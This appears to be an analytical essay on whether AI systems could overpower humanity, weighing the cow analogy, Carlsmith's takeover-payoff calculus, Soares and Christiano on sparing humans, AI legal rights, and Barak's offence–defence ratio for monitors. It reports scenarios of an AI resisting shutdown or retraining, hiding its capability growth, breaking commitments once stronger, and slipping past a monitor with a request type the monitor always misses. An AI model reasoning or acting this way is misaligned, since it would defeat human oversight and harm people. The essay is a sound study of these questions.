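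*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a philosophical paper on theories in which genes and culture evolve together, treats Burke's story as one of the field's "compelling motivational narratives". That description seems right, because the disaster had other causes too. Burke was a poor leader, and he reached his depot only hours after the men waiting there had left.

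Bitter manioc, another of Henrich's examples, shows that individual reasoning can even get in the way. The root contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it at length. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over time, even when nobody can taste them. A cook who followed her mother's method would be safe without knowing why, but if she relied on her own judgement, she might stop once the bitterness had gone and slowly poison her family. The same paper argues that a population with fairly weak individual intelligence can invent and select practices over many generations and so produce things that no single genius could. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork developed through a series of worse versions.

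Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested a version of this claim by having people and learning bots produce virtual artefacts. They looked at how reasoning ability, ways of learning from others and population structure affected the results. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and did best when information from others was easy to get and the population was large but only partly connected. Individual reasoning also mattered a great deal, which counts against the strongest form of the cultural explanation.

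Researchers also disagree about how culture accumulates. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, the prevailing view is that each generation must copy the last one faithfully, but some researchers doubt that copying is necessary. *The origins of human cumulative culture*, which draws on studies of living hunter-gatherers, emphasises a "network memory", in which a group divides its knowledge among its members.

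Comparisons of children and apes suggest that humans bring to this process an unusual ability to learn from others. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet started school, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards and judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social tests, such as learning a solution from a demonstration, the children got about 74 per cent right and both ape species about half that. The experimenters were human, which may have lowered the apes' social scores.

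Some older figures suggest that a gap in reasoning opens later in development. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* reports them from a 1960s paper on learning to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The chimpanzees took 1.7 times as many trials as the children, who took 5.5 times as many as the best humans. These figures come from one puzzle in one old paper, and they can't separate the effects of brain maturity and education, because older people have more of both.

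### What a newcomer would inherit

In Grace's version of the objection, human-level intelligence by itself gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to the intelligence of the many people who lived between them, and to banks, messaging and other means of coordinating with strangers.

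She concludes that people expect too much of an AI system slightly more capable than a person. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of his time. An AI system somewhat better than von Neumann might shorten such a project noticeably, but people should not expect it to design better weapons than a whole society can. A system twice as clever as everyone else would get a larger share of existing technology, but its technology would not be twice as good.

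Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who publishes at Idle Words, had made a similar argument in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016). He said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

One reply is that an AI system, unlike a person on a desert island, would start with the written knowledge of the civilisation that trained it. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that a developer with a modern training program and the computers to run it in 1950 might not have got much out of it, because there was no internet for the model to learn from. This supports the critics' view that culture matters, but culture may not protect us, since developers have already trained AI systems on much of it. Grace largely agrees. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at drawing on humanity's shared knowledge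 and at coordinating, in which case her objection may make little difference to the outcome.

She does see limits. People also learn by copying habits and customs, and a factory embodies knowledge that its owner could not write down, so a system that had only read about these things might lack part of the inheritance. Its power would also depend on whether people let it own property, sign contracts or hold a job. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* suggests another limit. It classes such models with print and markets, which work only because people perceive a changing world, revise their ideas and invent new ones. On that view, a model could pass on a culture without adding to it. This is a better description of a system that only answers questions than of one that runs an experiment and uses the result to try something else.

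MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) presents an earlier version of its nation of scientists, a server farm with "an Einstein per blade" (one thin computer in a rack). Each Einstein starts with all of humanity's knowledge and quickly shares every insight with the others. Such a society could take on the Manhattan Project, which a lone genius could not. Derex and Boyd's results raise a doubt about sharing so quickly, since their groups did best when only partly connected, and identical minds that share everything might all get stuck on the same idea. But a developer, or the systems themselves, could split the copies into separate teams.

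### Cats and emus

Cegłowski's best-known examples are about clever people who fail to get what they want. Stephen Hawking could have understood his cat perfectly and still failed to get it into a carrier if it didn't want to go. Einstein could have used his hands, but his intelligence wouldn't have helped him with that. Cegłowski compares an AI system on a server to Hawking because it too would have to talk others into doing things.

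MIRI replies that a system with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat, and that people are much easier to influence through text than cats are, because they act on abstract ideas. The cat example therefore shows that capability is of little use without some means of acting on the world, which is a reason to restrict a system's access to money and helpers. It doesn't show that a capable party with those means would fail. An owner who loses one struggle with the cat is also still in charge, and decides what it eats and whether it has kittens.

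Cegłowski's example for groups is the Australian army's campaign against emus, which he tells as a comic defeat by guerrillas. In November 1932, farmers in Western Australia were losing wheat to about 20,000 emus, and the army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with a few soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The emus scattered into small groups and mostly stayed out of range. Meredith mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not catch the birds and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. When the army gave up in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills, with ten rounds used for each.

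The operation failed, but it was small and lasted little more than a month. The government had better results with bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. MIRI replies more generally that repeated encounters favour the side that can adapt. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

Mosquitoes would have been a stronger example for Cegłowski. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, more than a century after scientists learned that mosquitoes carry it. MIRI points to genetic modifications that make male mosquitoes father only sons and could in principle wipe out a species, but these have taken a long time to develop, given how much more capable humans are than insects. So a much more capable party can fail for a long time against opponents that are small, scattered and quick to breed. Humans are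 large, raise few children and depend on farms and power grids, so in this respect they resemble cattle more than mosquitoes.

A commenter on the LessWrong post describes another way for the less clever side to win. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve. This doesn't require great intelligence, but it does require the ability to do damage that the other side wants to avoid. Cows lack that ability, but people who can shut down data centres have it as long as the stronger party still needs those data centres.

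### Which premises the objection weakens

Premise 2 is wrong as it stands. Individual capability helped humans acquire culture, but without culture it gave them rather little power for most of their history. A defender can repair the premise by adding the factors it omits, as some versions of the analogy already do. Clearer Thinking (2023) attributes human power over chimpanzees to "intelligence, learning, and coordination" and asks what would happen if AI systems surpassed us at all three.

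The repair makes premise 3 harder to satisfy, because developers would then have to build systems that are also better than humans at learning and at working together. Copying largely meets the learning requirement. Whether it meets the cooperation requirement is less certain, because copies that can exchange messages quickly might still pursue different ends.

How much this objection weakens premise 4 depends on what kind of AI humans face. A single system somewhat more capable than the best human, with no money and few connections, would probably not have the power over people that people have over cows. The premise still looks plausible for a large population of such systems, or for one system that could do the work of a whole society. Overseeing a group that is collectively far more capable than its overseers may be no easier than overseeing a single superior mind. But if the advantage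 comes from sharing and numbers, people have more ways to limit it beforehand. They can stop copies from communicating, ration their hardware and bar them from owning property, and still get useful work from each one.

The objection does not challenge premises 5 and 6. Wherever a system's power came from, people would still need to know whether it would use that power against them and whether other AI systems would help them resist.

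## Whether overwhelming power would be used against the weaker party

Premise 6, that very powerful AI systems would use their power at humanity's expense, needs its own support, because being able to harm someone is not a reason to do it. A dairy farmer could slaughter his whole herd, but he would lose his living. The usual support is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system would have some reason to seize them whether its goal was to cure malaria or make paperclips. But most people also have some reason to rob a bank, and very few do, because they have better reasons not to.

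### When an attempt would pay

In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith lists what else must be true before a system would rationally try to take over the world. It must make plans and carry them out. It must also care about results in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and be useful. A takeover that takes a month wouldn't help a system that has five minutes to fetch coffee. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because customers want AI that can run a company or a research project, but he finds the case for very long-term goals weaker.

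Such a system would compare its best takeover plan with its best alternative. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system to steal $10 million and has an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, given that she would have to spend it on the run, and on how much she minds lying and stealing. It also depends on how much she fears prison and how happy she is in her job.

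The same comparison for an AI system can be written as a sum, where *p* is its chance of success. An attempt pays if:

*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > value of cooperating

Suppose success is worth 1 to the system, failure 0 and cooperation 0.3. The attempt then has a higher expected value than cooperation only if *p* is above 0.3. These values are made up, and the table changes them one at a time.

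| Case | Success | Failure | Cooperation | An attempt pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Humans offer better terms | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| The system dislikes what it would have to do | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 37.5% |
| Failure would be a disaster for the system | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Cooperation is worth nothing to it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

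A growing power disparity raises *p*. When *p* is 10 per cent, the system attempts a takeover only in the last case. At 50 per cent, it also does so in the first and third cases, and at 99 per cent it does so in all five. Better terms alone could then prevent an attempt only if cooperating were worth more than 0.99, or nearly as much as ruling the world.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument about AI takeover, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, assumes that some AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is almost certain, the system can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it objects to. For example, a system that objects to lying might find a way to deceive people that it doesn't count as lying. A slight preference for being in charge is then enough to motivate a takeover.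 In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI system with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that even a 1 per cent risk of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make this plan look much worse.

He adds that winning might not be worthwhile. Someone who would happily accept control of a flourishing kingdom might not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it.

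A commenter on Carlsmith's framework is more pessimistic because he expects almost no overlap between what an AI system wants and what humans could offer it. He therefore puts the value of cooperation very close to zero, as in the table's last row, where takeover is worth attempting even with a poor chance of success. Carlsmith is less worried, at least about systems of intermediate capability. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that developers don't need to give a system long-term goals that they would be happy to see it pursue to the limit. The table supports him for systems that would probably fail, since a moderate dislike of violence or a decent offer can be enough to stop them. Such motives and offers help much less against a system that is nearly certain to win, and Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible"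 that the first superintelligence would be nearly certain to win if progress were very fast.

### Bees, horses and sea cows

Another reply to premise 6, drawn from biology, is that powerful parties with different goals usually benefit, avoid or ignore each other, and seldom exterminate each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, apparently because they find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers move away from jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Greater capability need not change this pattern, because it makes cooperation, avoidance and killing all easier.

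The pattern looks less comforting if we leave out species that people have no reason to bother with. Humans have mostly treated the rest according to how useful those species were and what alternatives were available.

Honeybees have benefited from being useful to people. Farmers need them to pollinate crops, and beekeepers truck hives across the United States every year for the Californian almond blossom because nobody has found a cheaper way to pollinate that many trees. Horses were just as useful until people had engines. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell because tractors did the same work for less money and didn't need feeding when idle, not because people had turned against horses.

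Steller's sea cow also died out despite being useful to people. It was a relative of the manatee, up to eight metres long, and lived around islands in the Bering Sea. Europeans first described it in 1741, and hunters, who valued its meat, had killed the last known one by 1768. No hunter had a reason to spare a breeding animal that the next crew would kill anyway. Many other species have declined because people wanted the land they lived on. Livestock now outweigh the world's wild mammals by more than ten to one.

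Mutual benefit lasts only while the weaker side has something the stronger side can't get more cheaply elsewhere, and only if the stronger side looks after the supply. Avoidance and indifference last until the stronger side wants the space the weaker side occupies. Cows meet the first condition for now because they supply beef, but laboratory-grown meat may one day be cheaper.

A more powerful party doesn't always exploit a weaker one. Several million Americans still keep or ride horses because they enjoy it, and governments pay rangers to guard mountain gorillas that do no work for anyone. People spend this money because they care about the animals, so how an AI system would treat humans depends a good deal on whether it would care about them even slightly.

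### What it would cost to spare humanity

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gives two reasons why an AI system that didn't care about humans at all would kill them. First, it would use whatever resources it could reach, including the energy in plants and animals, which it could collect while also using the sun. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the system never touched a human. Second, he argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

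Soares then takes up the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. He thinks this is largely because we can't yet turn a cow's material into something more useful to us. (A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that taking cows apart is all we do to them.) He argues that an AI system that could rearrange matter well enough would take people apart to make "an even better trading partner". Soares agrees that humans would be safe if the system enjoyed having them around, as people enjoy horses. But he thinks making it care even a little would be almost as hard as fully solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

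Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, replied that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Sparing people would mainly delay the system, because industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product. He thought that keeping the Earth habitable might slow the system by about a month, which is about eight trillionths of ten billion years.

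If sparing humanity would take so little of an AI system's resources, very slight concern could be enough. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on animals they will never see, and on gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks that an AI system's preferences will probably be as messy as ours, and that there are many ways for it to come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. It might also have slight preferences against us, and with so little at stake for the system, a small preference either way would matter more than the value of our atoms.

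He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, mostly for other reasons. AI systems fighting each other might strip the Earth for a few days' advantage. A fairly weak system might need to threaten or kill people to win, and some systems might want the Earth for a giant data centre.

Soares answered that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He considered it moderately likely that a system would care a bit about something rather like humans, but expected it to replace us with a version it liked better. Dog breeding supports his worry, since people's fondness for dogs has led them to breed pugs that struggle to breathe.

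He also said, with some exasperation, that he had written the post only about a system that was entirely indifferent. Christiano's numbers make complete indifference a much stronger assumption than it first appears, though they don't refute that argument. Another commenter estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then lowered the estimate to about 20 per cent.

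Greater disparity makes a takeover more tempting, by Carlsmith's reasoning, but it also gives the winner less need to kill anyone, by Christiano's. The greatest threat to human survival could be a system just strong enough to win. A more powerful one might let people live but still leave them without any say in their future.

### Trade and law between unequal parties

Barnett, who disagreed with Kokotajlo about the conquistadors, doubts that violence would be worthwhile. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, he says that an AI system that wanted paperclips could demand the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. He argues that war is wasteful and might fail, and that other AI systems with something to lose would resist. He also points out that most people on Earth don't share his values, yet they haven't taken away his power. A comment on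 *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that economists routinely model strangers and companies as having entirely different goals, and that their models rarely predict war.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that trade could keep the peace, but think the law would have to change first. An AI system today is its developer's property. If 40 per cent of its goals overlapped with the developer's, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer would switch it off or retrain it. A capable system would expect this and resist, and people would respond with more force. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

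Threats of punishment would add little deterrence, because the system already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would also do little, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A system could then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up, and destroying the other would mean losing the prospect of many more such deals. In the table's terms, the value of cooperation is near zero under present law, and these rights would raise it.

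The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep this true for longer than many expect. Even if AI systems did every job better than people, they might gain by leaving some jobs to people and concentrating on what they did best. This is sound economics, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. A horse could still pull a plough in 1950, when its work was often worth less than its feed. People would also own land and power stations, which an AI system might want to buy or rent. But a system that could seize them at little risk would pay only if something else made it respect the owners' rights.

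*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining theory, in which rational states avoid war by dividing what they want roughly in line with their strength. Suppose Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, and each would lose 5 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, whoever won. Strongland can expect 75 per cent from a war and Weakville 15 per cent, so both prefer any deal that gives Strongland between 75 and 85 per cent. If Strongland's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent, it will refuse anything below 94 per cent.

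This corrects the earlier table, in which the value of cooperation stayed fixed as the system grew stronger. Barnett likewise argues that an easier takeover can also be less worthwhile, since a stronger system would get more from a compromise. Peace is therefore possible even under an extreme disparity, but only if the weaker side gives up nearly everything. Barnett concedes that he has not argued against a peaceful and lawful handover of control.

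Both sides must also expect the deal to last. Suppose an AI system has a 20 per cent chance of winning today and expects a 90 per cent chance next year. If it values cooperation as much as a 30 per cent chance of winning, it will keep its promises now and break them later. People who foresee this have a reason to shut it down while they can, and the system has a reason to hide how fast it is improving. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) treats such power shifts, and the difficulty of measuring what AI systems can do, as likely causes of conflict. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) notes that peace treaties between states are vulnerable to opportunism when nobody can enforce them. An AI system's contract not to attack humanity would have the same weakness, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach.

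One possible remedy is to make promises easier to check. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions tools that might one day verify an AI system's commitments by looking inside it. Goldstein also suggests measuring AI capabilities better and capping how far they improve. A cap would address the power shift most directly, because terms that satisfied a system this year would probably still satisfy it next year. But developers would have to give up the improvements they are competing to make.

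## The case that many moderately capable systems could contain a stronger one

A treaty between humanity and a much stronger AI system would need someone to enforce it. According to premise 5 of the argument from cows, no ally could make up the difference in power. That is true of cows, which no other species has ever defended against farmers, but humans might have weaker AI systems as allies. By the time a company builds a system capable of a takeover, the world will probably contain many slightly older or cheaper systems, and people could use them to guard networks, do research or watch the strongest system for signs of trouble.

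### North Korea two centuries too late

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, makes the best-known version of this case in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). His sixth thought is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and his example is North Korea. He says Kim Jong Un is probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived, and cites an estimate that Kim has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. North Korea might well have ruled the world with that arsenal 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in the world for output per head.

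Barak concludes that the damage a misaligned party can do depends much more on its relative power than on its absolute power. He accepts that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if there were no others. But he denies that there is any level of intelligence at which one misaligned system is enough to doom everyone. The outcome would depend on what the other superintelligent systems were doing, and on whether people could check that those systems were pursuing their assigned goals.

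North Korea illustrates relative power well, but it is a less comforting example of containment. Much stronger states spent decades trying to stop its weapons programme and failed. They now rely mostly on deterrence, which works because Kim wants to stay alive and in charge. An AI system with copies of itself on many machines might be harder to deter. North Korea is also weaker than its opponents in every respect that matters here, so it can't show that less capable parties could contain a more capable one. Barak mostly imagines loyal superintelligences containing hostile ones. Using moderately capable systems instead requires the further assumption that enough of them can do the work of a more capable one.

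### The condition as an inequality

Barak measures intelligence in units of *compute*, the processing power that AI systems run on, though he admits that this oversimplifies. In his model, attackers use some of the world's compute to do harm, defenders use some to prevent it, and everyone else uses the rest to make money. He thinks the present world order already works this way, because societies spend far more on police, armies and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states can spend on attacks. More intelligence makes each side's resources more effective, and if it helps both sides equally, the balance between them doesn't change.

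It may not help both equally, so the defenders' margin matters. The *offence–defence ratio* is the number of units of defensive effort needed to stop one unit of attacking effort. Barak gives no formula, but his condition amounts to this:

defenders' compute > offence–defence ratio × attackers' compute

Suppose that 1 per cent of the world's compute is hostile, 10 per cent is defensive and the other 89 per cent does ordinary commercial work. The defence then holds as long as stopping one unit of attack takes fewer than 10 units of defence. If it takes 20, the defenders lose unless they can double their share.

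Defenders might be able to get enough compute, because governments could order some commercial compute into service in an emergency. At most, defenders could use all the compute that the attackers don't have. If they needed *r* times as much compute as the attackers, they could then survive as long as the attackers held less than 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) of the total.

| Offence–defence ratio | Share defenders must exceed if 1% is hostile | Hostile share that would defeat even a full mobilisation |
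|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | about 9% |
| 50 | 50% | about 2% |
| 100 | 100%, which is impossible | about 1% |
| 1,000 | Impossible | about 0.1% |

The hostile share therefore matters as much as the ratio. Grace, in the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, suggests estimating it from how much of the world's thinking AI systems do, how much of that is directed at goals, and how much of that serves the systems' own goals instead of their users'. If AI systems did a fifth of the world's thinking, half of it were goal-directed and a tenth of that half secretly served the systems themselves, the hostile share would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how the share could be small even if AI were widespread. Grace adds that only part of this effort would go into taking over.

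Barak would like a constant and fairly high fraction of all compute to go to safety research and monitoring at every stage of AI development. Some researchers hope instead to build an AI scientist first, have it solve the safety problem, and only then release powerful systems. Barak doesn't expect such a pause, because companies in many countries are releasing systems as fast as they improve them.

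In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave took nearly the opposite view, that we are only as safe as the least safe model. Which view is right depends on the ratio. If it is in the thousands, Gleave is right, because one small rogue system can do irreparable harm whatever the other systems do. If it is 5, the police can deal with the least safe model.

### How large the ratio might be

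Barak gives several reasons to expect a manageable ratio. He thinks the difficulty of an attack rises faster than the damage it does, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He pictures the damage as an S-shaped curve, on which going from a terrible catastrophe to the death of everyone takes enormous extra effort. One reader replied that the record of terrorism may reflect terrorists' aims more than their abilities, since killing more people past a certain number may not help their cause.

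He also doubts that attackers are usually short of intelligence. At Pearl Harbor, on 11 September 2001 and on 7 October 2023, the defenders could have used more intelligence, both military and ordinary. The attackers might have called off all three attacks if they had predicted the consequences better. These cases suggest that a defender gains a lot from better warning. The point about prediction is less helpful, because an AI system that predicted well would give up only the attacks that were going to fail.

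The third reason is that defenders can rely on detection. A model has to refuse every dangerous request to prevent misuse, but a monitor needs to notice only one to catch a plotter. If a monitor has a 2 per cent chance of noticing each suspicious request, and a plot needs 200 of them, the chance that it misses them all is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. This assumes that the chances are independent, which would not hold if the plotter found a kind of request the monitor always misses and used it all 200 times.

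When readers pressed Barak on the ratio of defenders to attackers needed, he imagined the equivalent of 50 expert biologists trying to cause as much damage as possible and 5,000 trying to foresee and prevent it. He thought the 5,000 had a good chance, which means he was willing to bet on a ratio below about 100. One reader was unwilling to make that bet. He thought that for an attack meant to kill 90 per cent of people, the ratio was probably above 10 and plausibly far above 100 for some period of technological development. Neither had measurements, and Barak said that he was no biologist. The defenders in his example could just about handle a ratio of 100, but no defenders could handle the highest ratios the reader thought plausible.

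They also disagreed about how sharply the difficulty rises at the highest death tolls. Barak guessed that killing 99 per cent of people might be ten times harder than killing 90 per cent, while his reader guessed it would be twice as hard. The reader added that a takeover might require far fewer deaths. A system that began with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95 per cent of everyone else's would end up with about twice as much as all the survivors combined, and could then outgrow them. So humanity could lose control of its future well before extinction, even if Barak is right that extinction is extremely hard to bring about.

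### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019) generalises the worry about high ratios. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been helpful or mixed, but the urn may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. According to the hypothesis, technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world first gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. In Barak's terms, a black ball is a technology with a ratio too high for any realistic defence.

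Barak rejects the hypothesis. He expects that loyal superintelligences, if they outmatch hostile ones, will discover each dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which moved quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and imposed restrictions that few people would have thought possible in 2019.

His critics' best reply is that defenders may not have enough time. Barak had understood one of them to be claiming that some attacks have an infinite ratio, which he saw no reason to believe. The critic answered that a finite ratio can still be too high. Physics allows an asteroid heading for Earth to be stopped, but people in 1825 could not have raised the resources and knowledge to do it within a few years. There may also be several dangerous technologies, and surviving one does not help with the next. If ten arrived close together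 and humanity had a 95 per cent chance of withstanding each, it would have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of withstanding them all.

One of Barak's examples supports the critics. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method of making digital fingerprints for files, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. Barak uses the example to show that defensive work has to start early. It also shows that even when researchers find a weakness before attackers do, people can remain exposed for more than two decades if nobody fixes it.

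The pandemic is mixed evidence too. As one reader pointed out, the restrictions coped with a virus that killed a small fraction of the people it infected, and they cost vastly more than starting such a pandemic would. Governments also used up much of the public's patience. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak sounds gloomier about governments. He writes that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready, and that "it is hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction".

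Software security has become the first real test of whether defenders can stay ahead. *Monday AI Radar 19*, a newsletter, quotes a talk warning that language models can now find and exploit unknown flaws in important software by themselves, and that the roughly twenty-year balance between attackers and defenders is probably ending. In 2026, Anthropic responded by giving Mythos, a model it considered dangerous, to people who defend computer systems before offering it more widely. *AI 162 visions of mythos*, another newsletter, praised the decision. This is Barak's plan on a small scale, and software suits it unusually well because one patch can protect every computer that installs it.

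Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that powerful, aligned AI will be needed to secure infrastructure and to protect against rogue agents in real time. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The excuse is clearly tempting, since a company that wants to build the most powerful system in the world can always say that it is for defence.

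### A specialist on guard

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, proposed a more specialized defender in a 2016 post that he marked as not entirely serious. He wrote that engineers can already build machines that far surpass people at one narrow task, such as a $30 toy that will beat most of us at chess. If anyone were foolish enough to build a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that, given equal computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it could devote all of them to destroying its opponent, while the general AI would also be trying to take over the world.

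*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) doesn't address LeCun's proposal for a defensive machine that could destroy a malevolent one, though it answers the rest of his post. Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, wrote that he knew of nobody who feared malevolence, and that the fear was of incidental harm, as in Hawking's example of the anthill. This correction is fair, but it doesn't refute LeCun's proposal, since a machine that can destroy a malevolent system can presumably destroy an indifferent one.

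LeCun meant it at least partly seriously. In a public argument on Facebook in 2019, he repeated without the markers that a specialised machine with similar resources would win every time. He compared such systems to a police force with authority over AI systems but not over people. He also noted that a virus can kill a human despite being infinitely less intelligent. The example shows that an attacker does not need to understand its target as a whole.

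The argument is weakest in assuming that the guard can be specialised. A chess engine can be narrow because the rules limit what its opponent can do. A rogue system could hide copies of itself, earn money, hire people or forge evidence, and a guard would have to recognise all of these. A guard that knew enough about computer networks, finance and human deceit to do so would be close to the general system its engineers feared. A narrow guard looks much more promising for a narrow duty, such as watching one data centre for unauthorised copying.

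A system built as a guard can also go wrong. When the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested in the same argument that people could build well-armed protector robots, Stuart Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio took Russell to mean that the robots would be armed and might also have the wrong goals. LeCun replies to such worries that engineers can modify a machine's objectives directly, whereas societies have to shape people indirectly through schools and laws. The two sides disagree about how well engineers can do this.

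### Giving everyone a system

Hotz accepts that AI systems will seek power, and thinks no technical method will make them care about people. He proposes developing AI quickly, publishing it openly and spreading it so widely that no system can gain absolute power over the rest, instead of leaving the defence to a few companies. He also sees open access as a protection against governments.

His reasons are clearer in a 2023 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. Asked whether a superintelligent machine might ignore us, he said that the danger was "other humans using the machine". He imagines a feed of videos so absorbing that nobody can look away. About one humanity's worth of intelligence produces what people watch today, and he thinks a hundred humanities' worth would overwhelm them. If the danger is that somebody else owns that much intelligence,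 it makes sense to want some of your own.

In the interview, Hotz says he expects AI to destroy everything we now call society, though not the human species. He thinks the machines would probably die out afterwards because, unlike birds, they can't reproduce without chip factories. His case for spreading AI is therefore that the alternatives are worse.

Wide distribution protects people against a single owner with a monopoly, a case Barak also considers hopeless. It helps much less against many small attackers. Giving everyone systems increases the compute of defenders, attackers and bystanders, and if defenders need 50 times as much compute as attackers, a world in which 3 per cent of owners are hostile can't defend itself. Open publication also makes attacks harder to detect, because a company can monitor the requests customers send to its servers but can't see what someone does with a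 copy at home. Barak's and Hotz's proposals both aim for a balance of power, in which no party can overcome the rest because the others can combine against it, but a policy that helps one proposal could undermine the other.

### People with tools, and people with companies

Grace doubts the strongest AI systems would be as far ahead of humans as the cow analogy suggests, because humans would have AI too. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022. If every new ability is also available as a tool, people with tools might remain almost as capable as systems that act on their own.

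Grace lists the advantages an agent would still have over a person using tools. Some abilities may not exist in tool form, because training might produce an agent whether or not anyone wanted one. An agent can choose each step with the final goal in view. It also uses its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool, much as someone who can multiply in her head does so more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Grace thinks this smoothness matters little for large, slow decisions such as buying a house, where reaching for a tool takes a tiny part of the time. She expects agents to do better when the situation changes quickly.

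Defence against an attack often requires acting faster than people can confer. A team with excellent tools could design a vaccine or plan a budget about as well as an agent could, but it could not respond in time to a break-in that is over in minutes. Defenders would therefore want agents of their own for the fastest work, and would have to be able to trust them. Grace expects distrust to slow the adoption of agents in general. People who can't verify a system's goals have a reason to give the job to a human with tools, even if the job is done somewhat less well.

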